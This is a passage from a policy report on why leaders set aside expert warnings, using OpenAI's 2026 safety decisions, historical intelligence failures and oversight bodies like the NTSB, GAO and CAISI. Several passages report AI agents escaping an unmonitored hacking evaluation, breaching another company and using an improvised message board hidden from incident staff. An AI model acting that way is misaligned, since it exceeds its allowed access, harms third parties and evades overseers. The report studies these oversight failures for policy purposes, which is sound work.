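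OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff that July. The Next Web reports that the company placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February and led the Preparedness team, moved to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Adnkronos. OpenAI denied disbanding the team.

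OpenAI still acted on test results soon after the reorganisation, when it delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But specialists who move into research teams may have less time to study dangers that are several years away. Scandinaro's new job is an exception, because it deals with recursive self-improvement, which has not happened yet.

### A hurried launch in 2024

A release date can limit what a unit is able to learn, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows. The company tested the model under its then-new Preparedness Framework, and members of the safety team told the Washington Post that they had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. The tests took one week, and the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

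The tests found no danger serious enough to block the release, so the company did not override an alarming result. But a week leaves evaluators little time to investigate anything unexpected, and they might report finding no serious danger without having had time to look properly.

### Acting on forecasts

In 2026, OpenAI seems to have responded more readily to measured results and incidents than to forecasts. It had treated its models as highly capable at hacking since February, and public trend lines suggested that these abilities would keep improving. Yet it left many test and training runs unmonitored until its agents had broken into another company.

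But OpenAI has sometimes prepared for risks in advance. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it announced that it was strengthening safeguards and expanding its tests. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December the company was already planning as though new models could pose a high cyber risk. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyber risk, so it had at least two months to prepare.

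OpenAI's decision in August to hold its largest training run is a stronger counterexample, because the company had not yet trained the model. It based the decision partly on what it expected from coming models. But it acted after the Hugging Face breach, when its managers had just seen the danger for themselves. In 2025, its forecasts had led it to add safeguards while it continued work on its models. The evidence suggests that OpenAI will prepare because of a forecast, but has stopped work only after a worrying test result or an incident. A few cases from one company do not show that others behave the same way, and companies may also act on forecasts without announcing it.

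A company can reasonably rely more on measured results than on forecasts. If a pause costs $100 million and forecasts of danger are right one time in three, the company will spend $300 million on pauses for each real danger. If test results are right nine times in ten, the figure falls to about $111 million. A company should therefore demand more certainty before an expensive pause than before a cheap precaution, such as extra monitoring.

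But a company can safely wait for a test result only if the test is safe. In July the agents did the damage during the evaluation meant to measure their abilities. OpenAI would have needed to secure that evaluation in advance, in case the model was better at hacking than staff expected.

### The companies' statements on pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic had argued against one careful developer stopping alone while its competitors continued.

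Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's position on 9 September. He argued that developers and governments need shared standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. He wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, and that a company should slow down if it cannot otherwise meet certain safety requirements. Since he was writing about systems that did not exist, the post is good evidence that forecasts influence the company's public position.

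It is weaker evidence that forecasts will change OpenAI's decisions. Lehane did not specify a capability at which OpenAI would stop, and the company still aimed to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. He also called for mandatory national rules for all the leading laboratories. He may be sincere, but OpenAI would give up less under such rules than by stopping on its own, because its competitors would have to follow them too.

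In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for shutting down research jobs, and began requiring safety cases for jobs in which a model acts as an agent. These measures made it easier to stop dangerous work and could have shortened the delay in September, when staff took hours to stop a training run, but they do not slow the company's work as a whole.

It is too early to judge Amodei's appeal by METR's study of the speed of Anthropic's research, because most of the faster growth that METR measured came before the appeal. If METR repeats the measurement in 2027, the result could show whether Anthropic has slowed down.

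## Why is such advice set aside?

Decision-makers sometimes have good reason to set a warning aside, because acting on it would do more harm than it would prevent. They may also dismiss it because it is vague or unwelcome, or because they distrust the person giving it. Some warnings never get past junior staff. Research on wars, epidemics and environmental policy supports all these explanations to some degree. In the AI cases, the best-documented cause is the distance between the people who notice a danger and the people who can act on it.

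### When ignoring a warning is rational

A simple rule compares the price of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Let p be the probability of the harm, C the cost of acting, L the loss if the harm occurs, and r the share of that loss that acting prevents. Acting costs C for certain and saves prL on average, so it pays when

p > C/(rL)

Suppose a company could delay a model at a cost of £1 million, and the delay would prevent half of a possible £50 million loss. The delay is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%. If forecasters put that probability at 10%, the delay saves £2.5 million on average, well above its cost. Two common changes to the situation make the delay no longer worthwhile.

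| Situation | C | r | Loss the decision-maker bears | Threshold | Average saving to the decision-maker at 10% | Act on a 10% forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delay prevents half the loss | £1m | 0.5 | £50m | 4% | £2.5m | Yes |
| Rivals release similar models anyway | £1m | 0.1 | £50m | 20% | £0.5m | No |
| The decision-maker bears a tenth of the loss | £1m | 0.5 | £5m | 40% | £0.25m | No |

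If rivals go ahead anyway, a delay would cost £1 million and save the world only £500,000, so even a leader who cared equally about everyone would refuse it. If instead the company bears a tenth of the loss, a delay would save society £2.5 million, but most of that saving would go to other people, so refusing is rational for the company and bad for everyone else. If both conditions hold, the probability of harm would have to reach 200% to justify a delay, so the company would not delay even if it were certain of the harm.

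Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it expected less careful developers to carry on if it stopped alone, which is an argument about r. British ministers make a similar argument for preferring an international agreement to a national law. But r depends on what other developers do. If every developer delayed, r would return to 0.5 and the threshold to 4%.

A company also has an interest in underestimating r. If it puts r at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3, it will demand a 20% probability before it acts, although the correct threshold is about 7%. Outsiders can rarely check the estimate, because nobody knows how competitors would have responded to a pause that never happened.

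The rule weighs a loss by its probability times its size, but a loss that would bankrupt a company or kill thousands of people should count for more than that. The rule also covers only the choice between acting now and never acting, although a leader can often wait for better evidence.

### The price of waiting

Waiting makes sense if new evidence will arrive soon and the danger is not growing. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses Pearl Harbor as its case, models this choice for an intelligence analyst who has seen a few signs of an attack and can either alert her superior now or wait to learn more. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is and how the crisis is developing.

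Frontier AI has been developing fast enough to make long waits expensive. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles twice in eight months, so a decision taken eight months after a test faces systems with four times the measured horizon:

2^(8/4) = 4

Suppose a unit measures a horizon of 3 hours in January. Its staff take two months to write the report, officials consult for three, and the minister takes another three to decide. If the horizon of the best systems doubles every four months, it would reach 12 hours by September. It would be about 6.6 hours if the doubling time were seven months, and about 19 hours if it were three.

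The wait does little harm if the minister is deciding only about the model the unit tested, because that model has not changed. It matters much more for a law or a safeguard, which has to deal with September's models. If a safeguard would have prevented half the loss from January's models but prevents only a quarter of the loss from September's, the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from 4% to 8%. A forecast of 6% would then have been enough in January but not in September, unless the stronger models had also made the harm more likely or more severe, as they probably would have.

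People often wait to act even when they have been warned. In his foreword to a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces in part, the economist Thomas Schelling listed several ordinary reasons for being caught by surprise. They include procrastination, long internal disagreements, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He added that people tend not to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late.

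A field experiment on severe weather, summarised in PreventionWeb's *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, found that people changed their behaviour more when the warning came closer to the forecast event. The researchers suggested that fear of an imminent threat was an important motive. If leaders behave this way too, they will respond most readily when they have the least time left. OpenAI's record fits this pattern, because the company has used forecasts to prepare but has stopped work only after a worrying test result or an incident. But company leaders have staff to plan ahead for them, so a household preparing for a storm is a poor model of how they behave.

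### Signals and noise

The history that Schelling introduced is *Pearl Harbor* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. She asked why Japan was able to surprise the United States in December 1941 when American officials had so many signs that an attack was coming. Her answer was that the useful signs, or signals, were mixed with much noise, meaning information that pointed elsewhere. Some reports suggested that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Several agencies each held part of the information. Bureaucracy slowed some reports and secrecy rules held back others, so nobody at the centre had put it all together.

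According to this argument, a government can possess a warning that none of its leaders has received, and collecting more information may not help, since more reports bring more noise. Schelling drew a further lesson from the book, that the greater danger was "a poverty of expectations", in which officials concentrate on a few familiar threats and neglect more likely ones. OpenAI made a related mistake in 2026 when it left a model unmonitored because staff had underestimated what it could do.

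Wohlstetter's evidence comes from one disaster, Pearl Harbor, and noise may not fully explain even that. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* also blames gaps in what American officials knew about Japanese intentions, and even perfect sorting of the reports would not have filled those gaps.

Unlike the analysts tracking the Japanese navy in 1941, AI evaluators who get a puzzling result can run the test again with more computing power, different instructions or a second team. Noise should therefore be easier to reduce in a planned capability evaluation than in military intelligence. It remains a problem in day-to-day monitoring, where staff have to pick out one important alert from many unimportant ones.

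### Leaders who hear and dismiss

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that better organisation would not solve the problem. He said that in the most serious failures, analysts had usually found the relevant facts, and leaders often heard correct estimates but dismissed them. He concluded that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms decay with time.

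Two crises in the 1970s illustrate why reforms disappoint. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. Before the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, however, officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule that officials should trust finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

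Betts applied the same reasoning to other popular remedies: worst-case analysis, appointing a devil's advocate, merging agencies, and having several advisers argue opposing cases. He judged each of them either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems. An adviser who always reports the worst case, for example, will raise many false alarms. If several experts disagree, a leader who is not an expert will struggle to choose between them. Even junior officials are short of time. Betts recalled that while briefly on the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his own work.

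Even if some failures are inevitable, as he argues, reform could still halve their number. He also drew mainly on famous failures, which cannot show how often leaders accepted a correct warning. His most useful point for AI is that a unit can do its job well and still have no effect. More money for testing would not help if leaders were already hearing accurate findings and dismissing them.

### Reports that were never clear warnings

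According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), the college's Christoph Meyer kept reading that leaders had ignored excellent early warnings of disasters, and wondered whether there had really been so many warnings, or such good ones. In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto compared how the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe dealt with warnings. They studied the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

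*When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most reports about foreign countries either were not presented as warnings or contained warnings that were heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting. The book therefore treats warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of the warner as well as the recipient.

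Meyer and colleagues' *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* distinguishes three kinds of claim that a warning can make: knowledge claims about what is likely to happen, relevance claims about why it matters to the recipient, and action claims about what the recipient should do. Most capability evaluations make only knowledge claims. A minister who reads that a model can complete a 12-hour hacking task still needs to know which services are exposed and what to order the department to do.

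Six factors did most to explain which warnings persuaded:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much the recipient had at stake politically in the country
- the ability and credibility of the insiders who gave the warning
- whether a small group of credible outsiders, such as journalists, took up the issue
- how many other issues were competing for attention
- which policies the recipient already favoured

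*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes the people who tend to succeed at warning decision-makers. They have a good record and already have some of the decision-makers' personal trust. They also know the decision-makers' concerns, share their broad political outlook and are willing to risk their own careers. The advice is practical, but a leader who listens mainly to people with a similar outlook may miss an accurate warning from an opponent.

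Four conflicts are too few to measure how much each of the six factors matters, and a war in another country differs from a product that a company is about to sell. Meyer also accepts that the main explanation may ultimately be decision-makers who cannot deal with uncomfortable advice, or who create a culture in which officials protect themselves from blame.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

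Environmental researchers Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that people use technical information only if they see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time, credible if they find it scientifically believable, and legitimate if they think its producers followed a fair process and took account of their interests. Each quality has to reach some minimum level, so making advice more credible does not help if its audience considers it irrelevant.

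The strongest evidence comes from comparisons. In the Pacific, American agencies and universities founded a centre in 1994 to forecast the effects of El Niño, a periodic change in the ocean that disrupts rainfall. The centre's staff regularly met water managers, farmers and emergency officials, used their local data, and gave them forecasts as specific as the expected rainfall on one side of an island. Southern Africa had no comparable centre, and farmers there often received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

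A comparison of American water districts gave a similar result. In south-west Nebraska, local officials brought farmers, state managers and scientists together to build models of a shrinking aquifer. The farmers and managers chose questions they wanted answered, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping. Several Texas districts lacked such links with scientists. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to restrict pumping but had no evidence that would convince local people.

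If officials help choose the questions, the answers become more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political influence. UK AISI runs this risk because its chief technology officer has also been the prime minister's adviser.

The comparisons leave other explanations open. Farmers in southern Africa may also have lacked the means to act on even a well-explained forecast. The reasoning can also be circular, since a researcher who knows that officials ignored a report may conclude that it lacked salience. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for balancing the three qualities. A year later, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the group claimed only that attention to all three makes such efforts "more likely to be effective". According to *Volcano alert level systems*, that paper drew on more than 30 case studies, so the pattern rests on more than a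 few examples.

### Six causes and the AI evidence

These studies suggest six reasons why a leader may fail to act on advice, other than a sound judgement that acting would not be worthwhile. The AI cases support some of these reasons more strongly than others.

**Distance from the decision-maker** is the best-supported explanation. Wohlstetter found it at Pearl Harbor, and OpenAI's own report describes a 2026 case in which a team saw agents using an improvised message board in May, but senior incident staff still did not know about it in early July. The company had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing fact. Closeness alone is not enough, though, since Betts gives examples of leaders who heard accurate estimates and dismissed them.

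The evidence partly supports the view that advice is set aside because of its **unwelcome implications**. During the Vietnam War, CIA analysts criticised the results of American bombing early on, but the agency also produced some more optimistic assessments. Betts records that in June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew President Johnson's attention directly to one of these. In AI, Jan Leike complained on leaving OpenAI that safety had taken second place to products. He knew the company well but was one party to a dispute, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can act on an unwelcome test result.

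The evidence that advice is set aside because of **distrust of the source** is also mixed. Meyer observes that decision-makers learn to look for the interest behind a claim because warnings so often come with a request for money. He cites reporting that American officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias about China. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* adds that recipients may see a warning as an attempt to shift blame onto them. The nearest AI case is the removal of Collin Burns as head of CAISI, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a different account, and no public report links his removal to a finding that officials ignored.

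**False alarms** are a well-documented reason why people set advice aside in other fields, but in AI their effect is conjecture. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, lost some credibility because of the mistake in May. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he failed to persuade his colleagues. Betts takes this account from the scholar Michael Handel. Similarly, Meyer suggests that memories of Britain's alleged overreaction to swine flu in 2009 may have slowed its response to the coronavirus.

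Under the cost and loss rule, a false alarm can have this effect on an otherwise rational leader because fear of another embarrassment adds to C, the cost of acting. If C triples from £1 million to £3 million in the first case above, the threshold rises from 4% to 12%, and the leader no longer acts on a 10% forecast. OpenAI's on-call staff may have grown accustomed to harmless alerts when they let a hacking test continue in June 2026, but it is unclear how many earlier alerts had proved harmless.

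**Vague probabilities** make the rule hard to apply. A "serious risk" might mean 3% to the adviser and 30% to the minister, which would lead to opposite decisions if the threshold is 4%. Meyer urges experts to be more precise about the likelihood, timing and scale of what they expect. He cites a Reuters investigation suggesting that British scientists could have spelled out the probable number of coronavirus deaths earlier.

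But describing the consequences in detail may not be enough. In the weather experiment, warnings that described the likely damage changed behaviour no more than warnings that gave only facts such as the wind speed. Miles Brundage's 2024 warning that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for powerful AI is the closest AI example, since it gave no probability or date. Whether a more precise warning would have changed any decision is conjecture.

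Officials may also lack **a feasible option**. Meyer thinks Imperial College London's coronavirus model was influential partly because it gave expected death rates for each policy under discussion. But British officials at first thought a lockdown was inconceivable and did not examine it in depth. An adviser who proposes only what leaders already consider feasible can therefore leave out the option they will need. UK AISI's trends report made no policy recommendations, which might help explain why no frontier AI law followed. This is the weakest of the six explanations in the case of AI, because ministers had their party's manifesto promise and a parliamentary committee's proposal to work from.

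Outsiders often cannot tell these causes apart, or distinguish any of them from a reasonable refusal. A chief executive who dislikes a warning and one who has concluded that a pause would achieve nothing both carry on with the release, and they might not record or publish their reasons. More than one cause can also operate at once. In the OpenAI case, some staff lacked information while others had it and misjudged it.

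### The problem of hindsight

A warning looks clearer once people know what happened next. The 1994 Rwandan genocide is the best-known supposed example of leaders ignoring plentiful warnings. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, in *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, checked the sources that earlier writers had cited. Most contained no actual warning and gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers had claimed. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1965) found it difficult to recall the atmosphere before the Cuban missile crisis, only a few years after it.

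Successful warnings also tend to be forgotten. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that a disaster that does not happen attracts no attention, and that officials can rarely prove a forecast averted it. A good warning may even look mistaken if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is no longer possible.

The remaining record can be misleading. In an invented example, a leader receives 100 warnings, of which five are true. She dismisses the 95 false ones, acts in time on three of the true ones, and wrongly dismisses the other two, so she has judged 98 correctly. But historians later study the two disasters that followed, find a warning on file before each, and conclude that she ignored her advisers.

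This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the ignored warnings, but it does not mean leaders should dismiss warnings because most are false. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied predictions of war every year, and was "only wrong twice". Two wars in 47 years is a rate of about 4.3% a year. With the costs and losses in the first case above, where the threshold is 4%, he should have prepared for war every year.

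The signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach also look clearer listed together than they can have looked at the time, because they came weeks apart and to different staff. A fair judgement has to rest on what those staff knew then. The May decision is hard to assess on that basis because few details are public. The June decision is easier to criticise, since the responders already knew that agents had strayed outside the test.

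## Which arrangements make decision-makers respond?

A legal duty to reply gets advisers an answer but does not ensure that anyone follows their advice. By September 2025, American agencies had fully carried out 77% of the recommendations that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, made in fiscal 2020. GAO cannot compel agencies to act, and no AI tracking unit can cite a comparable figure. The main bill to establish CAISI in law would not require anyone to respond to CAISI's findings.

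### Accident investigators

Like an AI tracking unit, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has technical experts but no power to regulate. It investigates transport accidents and sends recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators. Congress separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department in 1974, according to the board's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), so it can criticise the department's agencies independently. Federal law requires the transportation secretary, but not companies, to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal.

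NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an official acceptance rate of between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. So little change over two decades suggests that each figure is cumulative rather than for that year alone.

For 2025, NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives counts instead of a rate. The board issued 131 recommendations that year, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable. Of these 76 closures, 88% were acceptable, but that figure overstates compliance because it leaves out open recommendations, which nobody has carried out or finally refused. The board had 1,143 open recommendations at the end of September 2025, about 14 for each one it had closed as acceptable in the previous 12 months.

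The board counts each new recommendation once but counts a separate closure for each recipient. If it sends one recommendation to three railways, and two comply while the third refuses, it records one recommendation issued, two acceptable closures and one unacceptable closure. Dividing a year's closures by the recommendations issued that year therefore gives a meaningless rate.

An individual recipient may also rarely act even when the average response is good. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did better, but InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the 1,396 recommendations the board had sent it since 2000 had either ended in an unacceptable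 response or been replaced with a new recommendation after another crash. A replacement does not always mean that the FAA refused the original, so the share it rejected is smaller.

In January 2025, an army helicopter hit an airliner over Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. But the board had spent two decades asking for equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The FAA had still not required it when the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified to the Senate after the investigation, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

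Congress can turn such advice into law, but that takes time too. In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring the equipment. The bill was still waiting for a House vote in February, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). In July, six months after the board's final report, its chairwoman was still pressing for action on its 50 recommendations (Homendy, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

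### Congress's auditors

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* uses a stricter measure, the share of one year's recommendations that agencies have fully implemented five years later. Partly implemented recommendations don't count. GAO's staff check agencies' claims by examining documents or interviewing officials, and a senior executive reviews each recommendation counted as implemented. The share for fiscal 2025 was 77%, just short of GAO's 80% target.

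The rate was 70% the year before, when GAO measured it after four years instead of five. Both figures cover the recommendations of fiscal 2020, so the increase means that agencies completed another 7% of them in the fifth year. GAO had expected about 4%, based on earlier batches.

Some recommendations take more than five years to implement. In 2016 GAO advised the Education Department to set minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the department did so in October 2024. This would be a failure in the five-year count. A longer window produces a higher figure, which may help explain why GAO reports that agencies have implemented about 84% of its cybersecurity recommendations since 2010.

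GAO's and NTSB's figures are hard to compare because they treat undecided recommendations differently. Suppose agencies carry out 77 of 100 recommendations, refuse 10 and leave 13 undecided. GAO's method divides by all 100 and gives 77%. The method behind NTSB's 88% leaves out the undecided recommendations, so it divides by 87 and gives 89%.

Neither method shows what would have happened without the advice, since an agency may have planned the change already. An adviser can also raise its score by asking for less. If a body makes eight trivial recommendations and two that would save many lives, and recipients accept only the trivial ones, its acceptance rate is 80%. An AI unit that adopted such a measure would need to report its most important recommendations separately. GAO does something similar. It chooses priority recommendations and writes to the heads of the agencies responsible, and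 it sent 31 such letters in fiscal 2025.

Most AI units could not calculate an acceptance rate for their advice, because they mainly report test results, which a minister cannot accept or refuse as they could a recommendation. To measure its influence, a unit would first have to number its recommendations, name a recipient for each and record the replies.

### Climate targets and budget forecasts

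Britain's Climate Change Committee advises on carbon budgets, which are five-year legal limits on the country's emissions. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to publish their reasons if they set a budget at a different level from the committee's recommendation. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the recommended levels, but they have been slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In its 2024 progress report, the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to reach the 2030 target. Ministers can accept a distant target and leave the expensive measures to their successors. A government could likewise accept an AI unit's long-term warning and put off acting on it.

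The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts Britain's economy and public finances. The chancellor can reject its forecasts but is expected to explain any disagreement to Parliament. Every chancellor since 2010 has used them as the government's official forecasts. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs, and the chancellor needs the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. In return, the law forbids the OBR to consider what alternative policies would achieve.

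These rules let a chancellor avoid an unwelcome forecast by not asking for one. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to produce one. Government borrowing costs rose sharply, and he lost his job within weeks. The missing forecast probably added to investors' alarm, but the tax cuts alone were enough to worry them.

In 2024 Parliament closed most of the gap by requiring the OBR to produce its own assessment if a government announces permanent tax or spending measures worth at least 1% of national income without requesting a forecast. No AI unit has an equivalent power. Under a similar rule, CAISI would have had to assess the danger when Lutnick blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026, whether or not he asked it to.

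| Body | Who has to answer | Recent measure of uptake | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transportation secretary, within 90 days | 67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable (2025) | Recommendations still open |
| GAO | Agency heads, who report to Congress | 77% fully implemented (fiscal 2025) | Partial action, and action after five years |
| Climate Change Committee | The government, by 15 October each year | First six carbon budgets set as recommended | Whether policies are enough to meet them |
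| OBR | The chancellor, if rejecting a forecast | All official forecasts since 2010 | Whether the forecast changed any policy |

### Three closed offices

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technical subjects to its members. A board with equal numbers from both parties oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. In 1995 a new Republican majority withdrew its funding to save money. Critics also complained that its studies took too long. The office closed even though Congress never repealed the law that created it, so a legal basis alone does not keep an advisory body running. The Government Accountability Office later took over part of the work and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019.

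The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had studied long-term military competition since 1973. It owed much of its independence to Andrew Marshall, who ran it for more than 40 years under presidents of both parties. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff moved to other posts, but the order also called for a plan to rebuild it around the department's priorities. Nine months later Congress gave the Pentagon a new duty to look ahead, through the AI Futures Steering Committee.

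The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the coming decades that American intelligence officials had issued about every four years since 1997. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the group's closure in August 2025. She said its draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda. That edition did not appear in 2025. Without the draft, outsiders cannot judge whether she was removing bias or suppressing an unwelcome forecast.

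In each case, the people who received the office's advice could also close it. Foresight offices are especially vulnerable to closure because their benefits are distant and hard to prove. GAO can tell Congress that its work produced $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2025, but an office that studies the next 20 years has no such figure to show a hostile minister.

### What the devices achieve

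There is good evidence that **a duty to reply** produces answers, but weaker evidence that it leads to action. As a rough comparison, the NTSB's own figures for fiscal 2025 show that federal agencies, many of which the 90-day rule covers, received 41% of its new recommendations and accounted for 56% of its acceptable closures. Private companies, which have no duty to reply, received 28% of the recommendations and accounted for 13% of the closures. This fits the idea that a duty helps, but most of the closures concern recommendations from earlier years, and federal agencies differ from companies in many other ways. The rail regulator's record shows that an agency can reply as required and do little else.

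A deadline for AI would have to be shorter than the NTSB's 90 days. If time horizons double every four months, the best systems' horizon would grow by about 68% while a minister took 90 days to reply, but by only 8% in two weeks, the period the EU's AI Office has to decide on a qualified alert. Someone also has to follow up on late replies. In fiscal 2025, NTSB staff followed up 138 times by email or phone with recipients who had not answered.

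**Publication by default** lets outsiders check whether anyone acted. Journalists could count the aviation and rail regulators' refusals only because the NTSB publishes its recommendations and their status. Nobody can do the same for CAISI's assessments since officials stopped their publication in June 2026. But publication mostly adds pressure, which a determined agency can resist, as the FAA did for 20 years. An AI unit would also have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish that it had sent a warning, when it did so, and whether the recipient had replied.

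**A fixed term** protects the head of a unit only if somebody enforces it. NTSB members serve five-year terms, yet in May 2025 President Trump removed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, more than a year before his term ended. The head of GAO has a 15-year term and is better protected, because the president cannot dismiss them and Congress can do so only on limited grounds. A better model for an AI unit than a term alone is probably the OBR's rule that a committee of MPs must consent to a dismissal. Such a rule might have kept Collin Burns at CAISI for longer than four days, or at least forced the White House to explain his departure.

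**A separate budget** stops the host department from quietly cutting a unit's funds, but whoever provides the money can still cut them, as happened to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NTSB is independent of the Transportation Department but still came under the government-wide hiring freeze of 2025. Its staff fell from 445 to 416, partly because departing staff were harder to replace. CAISI is more exposed, since a third of its 2026 budget comes from a loan.

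The most direct evidence from AI is for **thresholds agreed in advance**. OpenAI had defined a Critical level of hacking ability before it tested GPT-6 Astra, and it restricted work on the model once it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Setting the threshold early made it harder for managers to argue afterwards that the result was acceptable. But a body that sets its own threshold can change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Carbon budgets are harder to change because ministers need the committee's advice and Parliament's approval.

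None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single arrangement. GAO's head serves a long term, its reports are public, agencies have a duty to respond, and Congress is a powerful client, so GAO's 77% cannot be credited to any one of these.

### The bills on CAISI

Two proposals in Congress would give CAISI a basis in law. The smaller is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered and amended in the last week of June 2026. The 16 June draft (House Science Committee, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026) would legally require CAISI to do its testing work and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

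The bill's most useful provision would give the centre's director access to decision-makers. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This provision would have given CAISI's director a stronger claim to take part in the discussion about blocking Fable 5.

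The draft is weaker on the other devices:

- Nobody would have to reply to the director's assessments.
- The director "may" publish evaluations, but does not have to. A developer could also stop the centre from publishing any information it had supplied.
- The commerce secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term, with no limit on dismissal.
- The director would define which systems count as frontier models, but a high test score would not trigger any action.

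The bill would authorise $20 million a year, a third more than the centre's 2026 budget, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Transformer reports that some members wanted more, but a House rule on spending blocked their amendments. The centre could also hire up to 15 specialists on salaries as high as the vice president's. That might help it compete with AI companies for staff, although many of them pay far more.

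Under one clause, the commerce secretary would have to tell two congressional committees each year about dangerous capabilities that CAISI's director expected AI systems to develop. Congress would receive this forecast even if the White House ignored it, but the secretary, rather than the director, would send the report and could soften it first. CAISI's legal basis would also expire after five years, which would force Congress to review the centre's work but could leave the centre vulnerable if the review came at a bad time.

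Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better". That seems right, since a president could no longer abolish the centre without Congress but could still ignore it.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go much further. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Leading developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

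The draft was unlikely to pass. It would also override state AI laws, and most Democrats thought that provision too broad. By July its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately. The smaller bill was not yet law either. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

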